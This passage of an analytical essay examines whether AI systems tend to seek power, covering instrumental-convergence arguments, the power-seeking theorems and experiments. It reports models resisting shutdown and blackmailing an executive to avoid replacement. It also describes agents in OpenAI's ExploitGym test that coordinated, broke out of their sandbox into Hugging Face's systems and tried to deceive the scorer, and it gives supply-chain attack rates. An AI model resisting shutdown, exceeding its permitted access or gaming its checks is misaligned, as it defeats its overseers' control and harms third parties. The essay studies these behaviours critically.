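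This suggests how intelligence matters for power-seeking. A weak system with only a 1 per cent chance of getting permit B will settle for permit C or D and look harmless. Suppose it becomes capable enough to raise that chance to 95 per cent, while its goals stay the same. If its middle outcome is worth 0.5, it will now apply for permit B, because applying has become a good bet. It still wants the same orchard or lake and hasn't acquired a desire for power.

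Bostrom warns that an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation leads to more digits, but would change its behaviour at once if it expected more digits from destroying humanity. Testing a system while it is weak therefore can't fully establish what it would do with better options. Bostrom also thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice which means would serve their ends, so intelligence can help an agent find existing options as well as create new ones.

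But more capability improves the peaceful options too. A system that can earn all the money it needs by selling good software has less to gain from stealing it. In the permit example, the safe alternative becomes more valuable, so the agent should accept less risk to get permit B. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to accumulate resources would be irrational, because that would delay the milk.

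Some people have told Gallow that gaining power would have smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes we know what the superintelligence wants. He is right about downsides such as lost time, which matters only to an agent that has a better use for the time. The chance of failure is different. A thief's chance of getting caught depends on her skill and on the police, whether or not she minds going to prison.

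Someone can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each agree to any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. An AI that wanted power over its own work might never come into conflict with anyone, but one that wanted the same land or electricity as we do might. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others, which step 5 would have to establish.

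### What Sia would do

Gallow also draws the goals of his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, at random, but he ends up more sceptical. The main difference from Tarsney's approach is that Sia can care about how something happens as well as about the final outcome. An orchard under permit A and an orchard under permit B are different results for her, and we can't infer how much she likes one from how much she likes the other.

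The two permits now lead to five possible results, two under A and three under B. If Sia is equally likely to favour each of them, she picks permit B 60 per cent of the time, less often than Tarsney's agent, who picks it 67 per cent of the time. If she faces a choice between two actions with no further choices afterwards, Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are.

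He finds three tendencies that survive when desires are random.

The first is a preference for leaving less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a certain result and another leads to two results with equal probability. Sia might love or hate the certain result. The other action is worth the average of two unrelated values, which is less likely to be extreme. With several actions to choose from, the best is more likely to be one whose value varies a lot. Under Gallow's assumptions, the spread of an action's possible values is proportional to

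√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of its results. That gives 1 for the certain result and about 0.71 for the even gamble. The effect on behaviour is modest. In his illustration with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

The second tendency is to keep her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first prize. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible results, so if each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three. Gallow considers this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

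The third is a preference for having more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, one for each of the next ten days. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first day's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will wait that day nine times out of ten.

That sounds like a taste for survival, but Gallow shows that it isn't. Suppose Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one path starts with safety, and a great many start with pulling the trigger. All else equal, under his assumptions, Sia will probably pull the trigger. (Most people would call that a strange way to keep one's options open.)

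Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, technology or resources. He also warns that an action can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

His three tendencies also don't clearly point towards getting rid of humans. A plan to exterminate humanity might leave much to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, since dealing with others forces an agent to make decisions.

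Gallow's results depend heavily on how he samples Sia's desires. A real paperclip maker would value a million and one paperclips about as much as a million. Sia might love the first and hate the second, because her desires for any two possible worlds are unrelated. A goal like that is hard to serve with general-purpose means such as money. Goals that people can describe, such as making paperclips, curing cancer or winning at chess, usually have more structure, and having more of some resource tends to help achieve them. Bostrom and Omohundro had such goals in mind, so Gallow's results don't refute their claims.

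But anyone who restricts the argument to such goals is assuming something about what AI systems will want, and Gallow's conclusion is that we need evidence about that. Tarsney largely agrees, and says that he has given no reason to think the goals of actual AI systems will be anything close to random. He also notes that an agent might simply have an aversion to seeking power, although total ignorance of its goals would make an attraction equally likely. (For broader doubts about instrumental convergence arguments, he refers readers to the philosopher Nate Sharadin.)

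Gallow and Tarsney differ more on how strong a tendency to seek power has to be to be worrying. Gallow looks for a tendency strong enough to make catastrophe the default outcome, as Bostrom claimed, and doesn't find one. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. We would refuse to board a plane with a far smaller chance of crashing, even though a safe landing would be the default. But Tarsney's 50 per cent is only an example, and his theorems don't give a probability for any real system.

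Developers train systems for particular purposes, so a system's goals aren't random. If they train an agent to run a business and reward it for profit, more money will nearly always help it, and so will anything that keeps competitors away. Extra money will hardly help an agent trained to translate a letter and then stop. Step 4 is therefore more plausible for some systems than for others, and which kind people build depends on what they want the systems to do.

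## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

Real goals aren't chosen at random, but nobody knows exactly which goals future AI systems will have. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that power would be useful for most possible goals. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It was partly a response to critics such as LeCun and Zador, who think that people who expect machines to seek power are attributing human instincts to them. The paper's mathematics doesn't assume any instincts, because it models only situations and ways of getting from one to another.

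### A robot at the door

The proof uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player only needs to see the board, because the order in which the marks were made doesn't matter.

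Each state also has a reward, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent values future rewards. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. A patient agent has a *γ* close to 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher total reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents, so their agents know exactly how the environment works and never miscalculate.

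Suppose a household robot is at the door of a flat. It can switch itself off for good, or go in and stay indefinitely in the kitchen or on the balcony. Once inside, it can't get back to the switch. If the robot is patient, the few steps on the way hardly matter, so it has three options, which we can call resting states: off, kitchen and balcony.

### One half for off, two-thirds for the flat

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they consider many possible reward functions. For each one, they work out *V*(*s*), the highest total an agent starting in *s* could earn, and subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence. Then they average the results and rescale them:

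power = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

The rescaling keeps power from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If *γ* is 0.9 and an agent earns 1 at every step, its discounted total is 10. Subtracting the initial 1 leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. Power is therefore roughly the reward per step we would expect an optimal agent to earn before we know its reward function.

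Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the reward for being off at every step, which averages 1/2. In the flat, it can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. In general, *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the highest point is at *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. A state from which a patient agent can reach four resting states has a power of 4/5, and a state from which it can reach 99 has a power of 0.99.

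A state adds less to the agent's power if the agent can't stay there. If the robot started in the kitchen and had to come straight back whenever it stepped onto the balcony, its power would be only 7/12.

In this model, the reward for being off is as likely to be high as the reward for standing in the kitchen. Being off is the best of the three options for one reward function in three, and in those cases the robot should switch itself off.

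### What "most" means

The paper has two central theorems. According to one, if a state offers everything that another state offers, apart from the names of the places, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. According to the other, if an action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. (The second theorem also requires that the agent can't get into either region in some other way.)

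There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and reassign them to the states in every possible way. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the robot has six possible reward functions:

| Off | Kitchen | Balcony | What a patient robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Switches itself off |
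| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Enters the flat |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Enters the flat |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Enters the flat |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Enters the flat |

Any three different numbers would give four rows against two. In general, the theorems guarantee only that at least as many relabellings favour the option with more choices as favour the other. They also count every row equally, though according to a footnote in the paper, some rows may be more likely than others in practice.

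A related result is that patient agents tend not to end up in any particular resting state when others are available. This applies to resting at one spot on the kitchen floor as much as to being off. The robot can cross that spot and leave again, but it can't leave the off state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never being switched off. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, "if physically possible". They also conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

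Moving to a position with more power isn't always optimal, either. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. In the same way, a railway station offers more destinations than a bus stop, but most people wouldn't go there first on their way to the shops.

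### Sleep, sheep and three light switches

Thorstad separated the claim that power is useful from the claim that AI systems will pursue it catastrophically. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but he has three objections to using them as evidence for catastrophe.

One objection is that the theorems don't support the premise the argument needs, which is that AI systems would pursue power until humanity lost control. The theorems are about staying switched on, which is relevant later, to the question of why people couldn't simply turn off a system that was already trying to take over. And power in the technical sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent with a good goal, such as saving whales.

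This objection seems right. The robot takes nothing from anyone by entering the flat, because there is nobody else in the model. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether or when agents that seek power in their sense disempower others. Their conjecture about resources would fill this gap, but it hasn't been proved.

Thorstad also thinks the threat would be easy to remove. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Suppose our robot has no off switch but can enter a locked room with three light switches, which it can set however it likes. Three switches have 2³ = 8 settings, so the locked room has eight resting states, while the flat still has two. The best of these ten states is in the locked room for 80 per cent of reward functions. The room's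 power is 8/9, compared with 2/3 for the flat.

The counting argument implies that we could make most robots harmless by fitting some light switches, because most robots would lock themselves up to use them. If we doubt this, it is presumably because all eight settings would be much the same to a robot. That reason depends on the robot's likely goals rather than the number of states, so it is unclear why the number of states should be evidence about shutdown.

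A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences the agent cares about. For example, people would probably train a household robot to care about clean floors. The robot cleans no floors in the locked room, so the eight light settings there count as one. It also cleans no floors when it is off, so it would enter the flat.

I'd be surprised if anyone wanted to defend the alternative, but the reply changes the argument.

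The assumption that the robot cares only about clean floors is enough to show that it will always enter a dirty flat, whereas counting reward functions showed this for only two in three. Tarsney argues more generally that results which need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings can give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the existence of relabellings doesn't affect what an agent does. A robot with the rewards in the first row of the table switches itself off, whatever the other rows contain. The other rows matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with the rewards in one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have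 turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder as options, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 relabellings, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

Training can go wrong in ways that upbringing rarely does, though. In 2019, while OpenAI researchers were training a version of GPT-2 on people's ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. So values can be relabelled by accident. But the researchers noticed as soon as they looked at the output, and nobody would have released that model. The errors to worry about are those that testing misses, and counting all possible relabellings doesn't show how common those errors are.

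Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we know nothing else about it, but that we do know designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that doing so may be hard.

### Changing the target

The original theorems assume optimal agents, but no real system is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agents don't have to be optimal, as long as someone can redirect them by changing a setting, such as their reward function.

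The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose that for every setting that sends him to the ghost, *n* rearrangements keep him alive, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings keep him alive as kill him. Here *n* is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's.

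A wide range of agents meet this condition, including one that plans perfectly and one that settles for any outcome that is good enough. On the website TurnTrout, Turner adds an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly generated number. Even an agent that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random qualifies, since it survives two times out of three. An agent that always turns left doesn't qualify, because no setting will make it turn right.

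The word "seek" means little here, because it applies even to the random agent. That agent survives more often than not because there are two fruits and one ghost, and it would "seek" death if there were two ghosts and one fruit.

It also matters whether the settings assign values to the agent's actions or to where it ends up. Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, starts with the player on a platform with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose every action except climbing down is fatal. Most settings that assign values to actions will make the agent choose one of the four fatal ones, while most that assign values to where the agent ends up will make it climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

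Turner and Tadepalli connect their result to capability. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, whatever rewards developers assign to keys and swords. Go-Explore, a later method, probably can leave, so developers can redirect it to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to redirect as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function.

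However, developers only need to find a safe setting, even if most settings are unsafe. Similarly, people can find a station on an old radio when most positions on the dial produce static. The comparison would fail if some unsafe settings appeared safe until the system was deployed.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar, two researchers at DeepMind, addressed that possibility in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning goals for which everything the agent does in training is optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

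Suppose an agent enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and shutting down is the better choice under one of the goals that fit its training. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other new state. The altered goal fits the training just as well, because the agent encountered neither state in training. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can return to the other state repeatedly, so a patient agent with the altered goal carries on. If there are *n* states it can keep returning to, each gives a different swap, and avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

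This improves on the earlier theorems because the training now rules out some goals. Thorstad (2024) objected in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique, that such theorems make few assumptions about designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. Krakovna and Kramar let those choices determine the agent's behaviour in training, but its behaviour beyond training is still left to chance. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks it at random from those that fit, and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They call these simplifications and would like others to relax them.

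Shutdown also has to be new to the agent. If developers had trained it to accept shutdown in many situations, and it recognised the new situation as another of the same kind, the swap would no longer be consistent with its training.

The assumption of a random pick looks doubtful even in the paper's own example. The CoinRun agent kept doing what had worked before, rather than behaving as if each new position had been assigned a random value. Its goal was wrong but predictable. Such goals could still conflict with shutdown, since an agent that aims to reach the end of the level can't do so when it is off. Researchers would have to study what agents actually learn to find out how often such conflicts occur.

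### Turner's second thoughts

Turner came to doubt the setting of his first paper. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a very powerful AI. On TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He adds that the paper with Tadepalli, unlike the first one, "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents".

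A later version of the first paper adds a footnote about the assumption that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. This assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. The theorems apply to the trained robot only if the rewards in the table describe its goals.

He hasn't rejected the mathematics. In a later post on TurnTrout, he argues that instrumental convergence depends on "AI psychology", meaning how a system turns its motivations into plans. Some psychologies meet the conditions of his theorems, and agents that have them will tend to make similar choices. The conditions are sufficient, so a system that doesn't meet them may or may not seek power. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) also rejects a different counting argument, which concludes that training will probably produce deceptive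 systems because so many possible systems are deceptive. That argument is separate from his theorems, but anyone who accepts his criticism of it should hesitate to infer a claim about "most AI systems" from one about "most reward functions".

### What the robot has to know

The original theorems assume intelligence, since an optimal agent already knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues point out the odd result that, by their definition, you therefore have the power to win the lottery, because there is a policy that would have you buy the winning ticket. So they suggest a second measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows about.

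By this measure, greater intelligence can change which choice gives an agent more power, even if its goals stay the same. In the paper's example, an agent can go left or right. The left has two resting states, both easy to find. The right has one that is easy to find and two hidden ones, each reachable only by one particular action among more actions than anyone could try. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent that doesn't know about the hidden states has a power of 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Once it learns how to reach them, its power on the right rises to 3/4, so going right now gives it more power than going left.

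This fits Bostrom's point that more intelligent agents are better at noticing useful means. But in all these proofs the reward function comes from outside the agent, and its knowledge only affects how well it pursues the reward. If every state had the same reward, even an agent that knew about every hidden door would have no reason to prefer the flat to the off switch.

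## Do current AI systems seek power, and does it grow with capability?

Researchers have to test real AI systems to find out whether they try to gain or keep power, because theorems can't show this. They usually put a language model in a situation where some form of power would help with its task, then count how often the model pursues it. The power is often very modest, such as staying switched on for a few more questions.

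### The shop closes at six

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the script, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97 per cent.

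Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the models were simply facing two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If a shop assistant told to serve everyone in the queue and to close at six kept serving after six, we wouldn't conclude that she was clinging to her job. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models stopped resisting.

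Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance also depended on how strongly the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake. This could reflect self-preservation, or training on many stories in which robots fight for their lives.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people might base on such results. The weakest is that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next is that some future systems will too, unless somebody intervenes substantially. The strongest is that they will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiment is mainly evidence for the weakest claim. Even there, according to the paper, most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might well count against widespread resistance.

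### An affair in the inbox

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several companies in a higher-stakes, fictional scenario. Each model handled a firm's email and learned from it that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the models didn't blackmail anyone.

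So the models resorted to blackmail in response to the situation, not at random. But according to Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The story also included a secret affair and a deadline, so anyone who has read a few thrillers could guess that blackmail would come next.

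One result makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that this was a test. If it had only been acting out a story, we would expect it to blackmail at least as often when it recognised the story as one. (The model sorted the runs itself, though, so the two groups may differ in other ways.)

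### Eighty-two per cent or three

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a broader set of tests that includes tasks in which a model might avoid shutdown or copy itself to reach its goal. The paper reports more of this behavior in models trained heavily by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. That fits the worry that training models for results teaches them to look for ways to get them. But the two groups of models also differ in many other ways, including how well they reason.

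*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same tests on Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models and changed only a short instruction at the end of the prompt. One of the models showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69 per cent of cases when the instruction encouraged it and in 2.82 per cent when the instruction discouraged it. Those percentages would fit 58 and 2 cases out of 71, so the second is very rough, but the difference is much too large to be chance.

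If one line of text can change the rate this much, the model hardly has a fixed drive for power. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* describes the dilemma this creates. Safety requires that developers can easily steer a model to behave well, while security requires that attackers can't easily steer it to misbehave. The problem is worst for models that anyone can download and modify.

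### Nim and the orange

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new expressions. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for him in the jungle, but when he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's most famous long sentence used 16 signs to beg for an orange.

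Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in the research on AI:

- It relies on anecdotes.
- Studies often have no hypothesis and no proper control group.
- It is unclear what would count as scheming.
- Researchers describe the results in language that suggests beliefs and desires.

In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

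Another study reported that models "often" cheat at chess against a stronger program. The claim seems fair for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8 per cent. The study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have been playing badly.

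Summerfield and colleagues also think that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody would be alarmed if a model instructed to recommend one dessert wavered after reading that another was better. They argue that a model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down faces much the same kind of conflict.

They are right that wavering is weak evidence about a model's goals, but it can still do harm, depending on what the model controls. They also compare models to actors, since an actor who plays a gangster on stage doesn't go home and shoot his rivals. But a model that plays a gangster with access to a company's real email would send real threats. Whether the model was acting may not matter much to how dangerous it is. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in a different situation, which we can't learn from the actor's performance.

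The paper calls for better evidence about AI scheming, including how often a behaviour occurs and under exactly which conditions. It doesn't claim that AI systems can't or won't scheme.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them started communicating with each other and got into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

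Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

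OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so these were a small minority. If there were 20,000, only 6 per cent used the board. But of the 533 agents that were already on the board well before the attack, over 90 per cent took part in it.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

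The agents soon worked out the correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't just submit them because, from reading about ExploitGym, they had concluded that a second check would examine how they got each answer. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

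METR had an AI model go through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and list every reason they gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
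| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer. METR had no time to check the sorting carefully. The figures also depend on what the agents wrote to themselves before acting, and researchers disagree about how well such text reflects what produces a model's behaviour.

The row about infrastructure and login details comes closest to power as this debate uses the term, because these are useful for many purposes. The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Several ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances. One agreed to a test that might crash it permanently, and its record ends immediately afterwards. Another, under pressure to give up its remaining budget, wrote that its chances were poor and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". This behavior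 fits Bostrom's exception for agents whose copies can carry on, but not an instinct to stay alive.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative. In the records it searched, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted anyone. The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the automatic scorer, but METR saw very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

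(METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and Sol was one of the two models involved. METR warns that its summaries may have been too charitable.)

### A leaky sandbox or a means to an end?

The incident can be read as a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test, and they pursued access, information and allies because these seemed useful for passing it.

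LeCun disagrees. He gave his view in a Fortune interview that, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, covered the recent incidents with rogue agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, summarises his view as being that such agents came from leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Jordan is harsher in the interview with Cerf, where he contrasts OpenAI with chemical engineers, who would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He calls it science fiction to say that the agents are self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans.

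METR's findings don't support that last idea either. But flaws in the sandbox explain only how the agents got out, not why so many of them tried.

The agents were also not doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI had told them to exploit only the specified weakness and warned them that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

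The training makes Jordan's claim that OpenAI encouraged the behaviour more convincing. In one training task, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, but the site had no function for this. The agent got control of parts of the machine it wasn't supposed to use, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent over a training run that helped to produce the main model in the incident. The scoring rewarded this behaviour even though nobody wanted the model to learn it.

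The first signs were harmless. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note where it thought another agent might look: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

The two readings are therefore compatible. The agents pursued means to an assigned end, and because of poor engineering they learned to do so and were not stopped. The readings differ in what they imply about future systems. If poor engineering is the whole explanation, better tests and tighter sandboxes should make such incidents rare. But if capable agents tend to look for whatever means would help, engineers will have to anticipate a new set of means in every environment they build.

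An intermediate possibility is that an agent that has often been rewarded for trying doors may try every door it sees, without working out whether the room behind it is useful. The CoinRun agent had this kind of habit and ran to the end of the level even after researchers had moved the coin.

### Telling the readings apart

These ideas could be tested by giving the same agents tasks they can solve honestly. The agents should mostly stay within bounds if they were looking for means to an end, but continue as before if they were acting out of habit. The behavior was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that they were looking for means. But hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, giving them more time to come across a message board, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in.

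Researchers could also make power useless for the task, for instance by convincing the agent that its score was already final. An agent that wanted access only to raise its score would then have no reason to keep seeking it. An agent that still sought access might be acting out of habit or might value access for its own sake. A habit should mostly appear in situations that resemble the training, whereas an agent that valued access should also seek unfamiliar kinds of access.

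The most informative experiment would probably be to train a second copy of the model without rewarding it for probing. If the copy were just as capable but stayed within bounds, we could hardly attribute the attack to intelligence. If it learned to probe anyway, Jordan's explanation would be much less plausible.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced this tendency, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. This supports Jordan and LeCun, because only the model's surroundings had changed. It also agrees with the Qwen3 results.

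OpenAI's report doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear how reassuring this is. If the rate fell from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, about 100 of 20,000 agents would still do it. In the incident, one agent's discovery could be enough to draw in hundreds of others.

METR couldn't settle these questions, because the inquiry it had agreed on with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR would like a fuller investigation after such incidents. It would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

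### From 6.3 to 29.2 per cent

To see whether such conduct rises with capability, we need to compare different models on the same test. AISI published one such comparison on 28 September 2026, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The models worked in a simulation, without the filters OpenAI normally uses to block dangerous hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 6.3 per cent of runs, and a pre-release version of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29.2 per cent. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the models' task.

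That is an increase by a factor of more than four, but these are completed attacks. The share of runs with a completed attack is

share that try × share of attempts that succeed.

The headline figures, 6.3 per cent of runs for Sol and about 29 per cent for Astra, could reflect a difference in ability, in how often the models try, or in both. If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs, then 21 per cent of Sol's attempts and 97 per cent of Astra's must have succeeded, and the whole difference is in ability. If both instead succeeded in 60 per cent of their attempts, then Sol must have tried in 10.5 per cent of runs and Astra in nearly 49 per cent, and the whole difference is in their tendency to try.

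The distinction matters for the argument about power, though not for a company whose software gets attacked. Step 2 is already the claim that more intelligent systems can do more, but step 5 holds only if they also try. To measure whether they try, testers would have to count failed and abandoned attempts too, or make the attack easy enough for every model to carry out.

OpenAI's figures on probing during training are closer to a measure of tendency, since an agent can probe a system without getting in. Probing increased while the model was presumably becoming more capable. But the rewards that made the model better at its tasks also rewarded probing, so we can't tell whether capability alone would have had the same effect. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during a training run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't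 supposed to share, became much more common.

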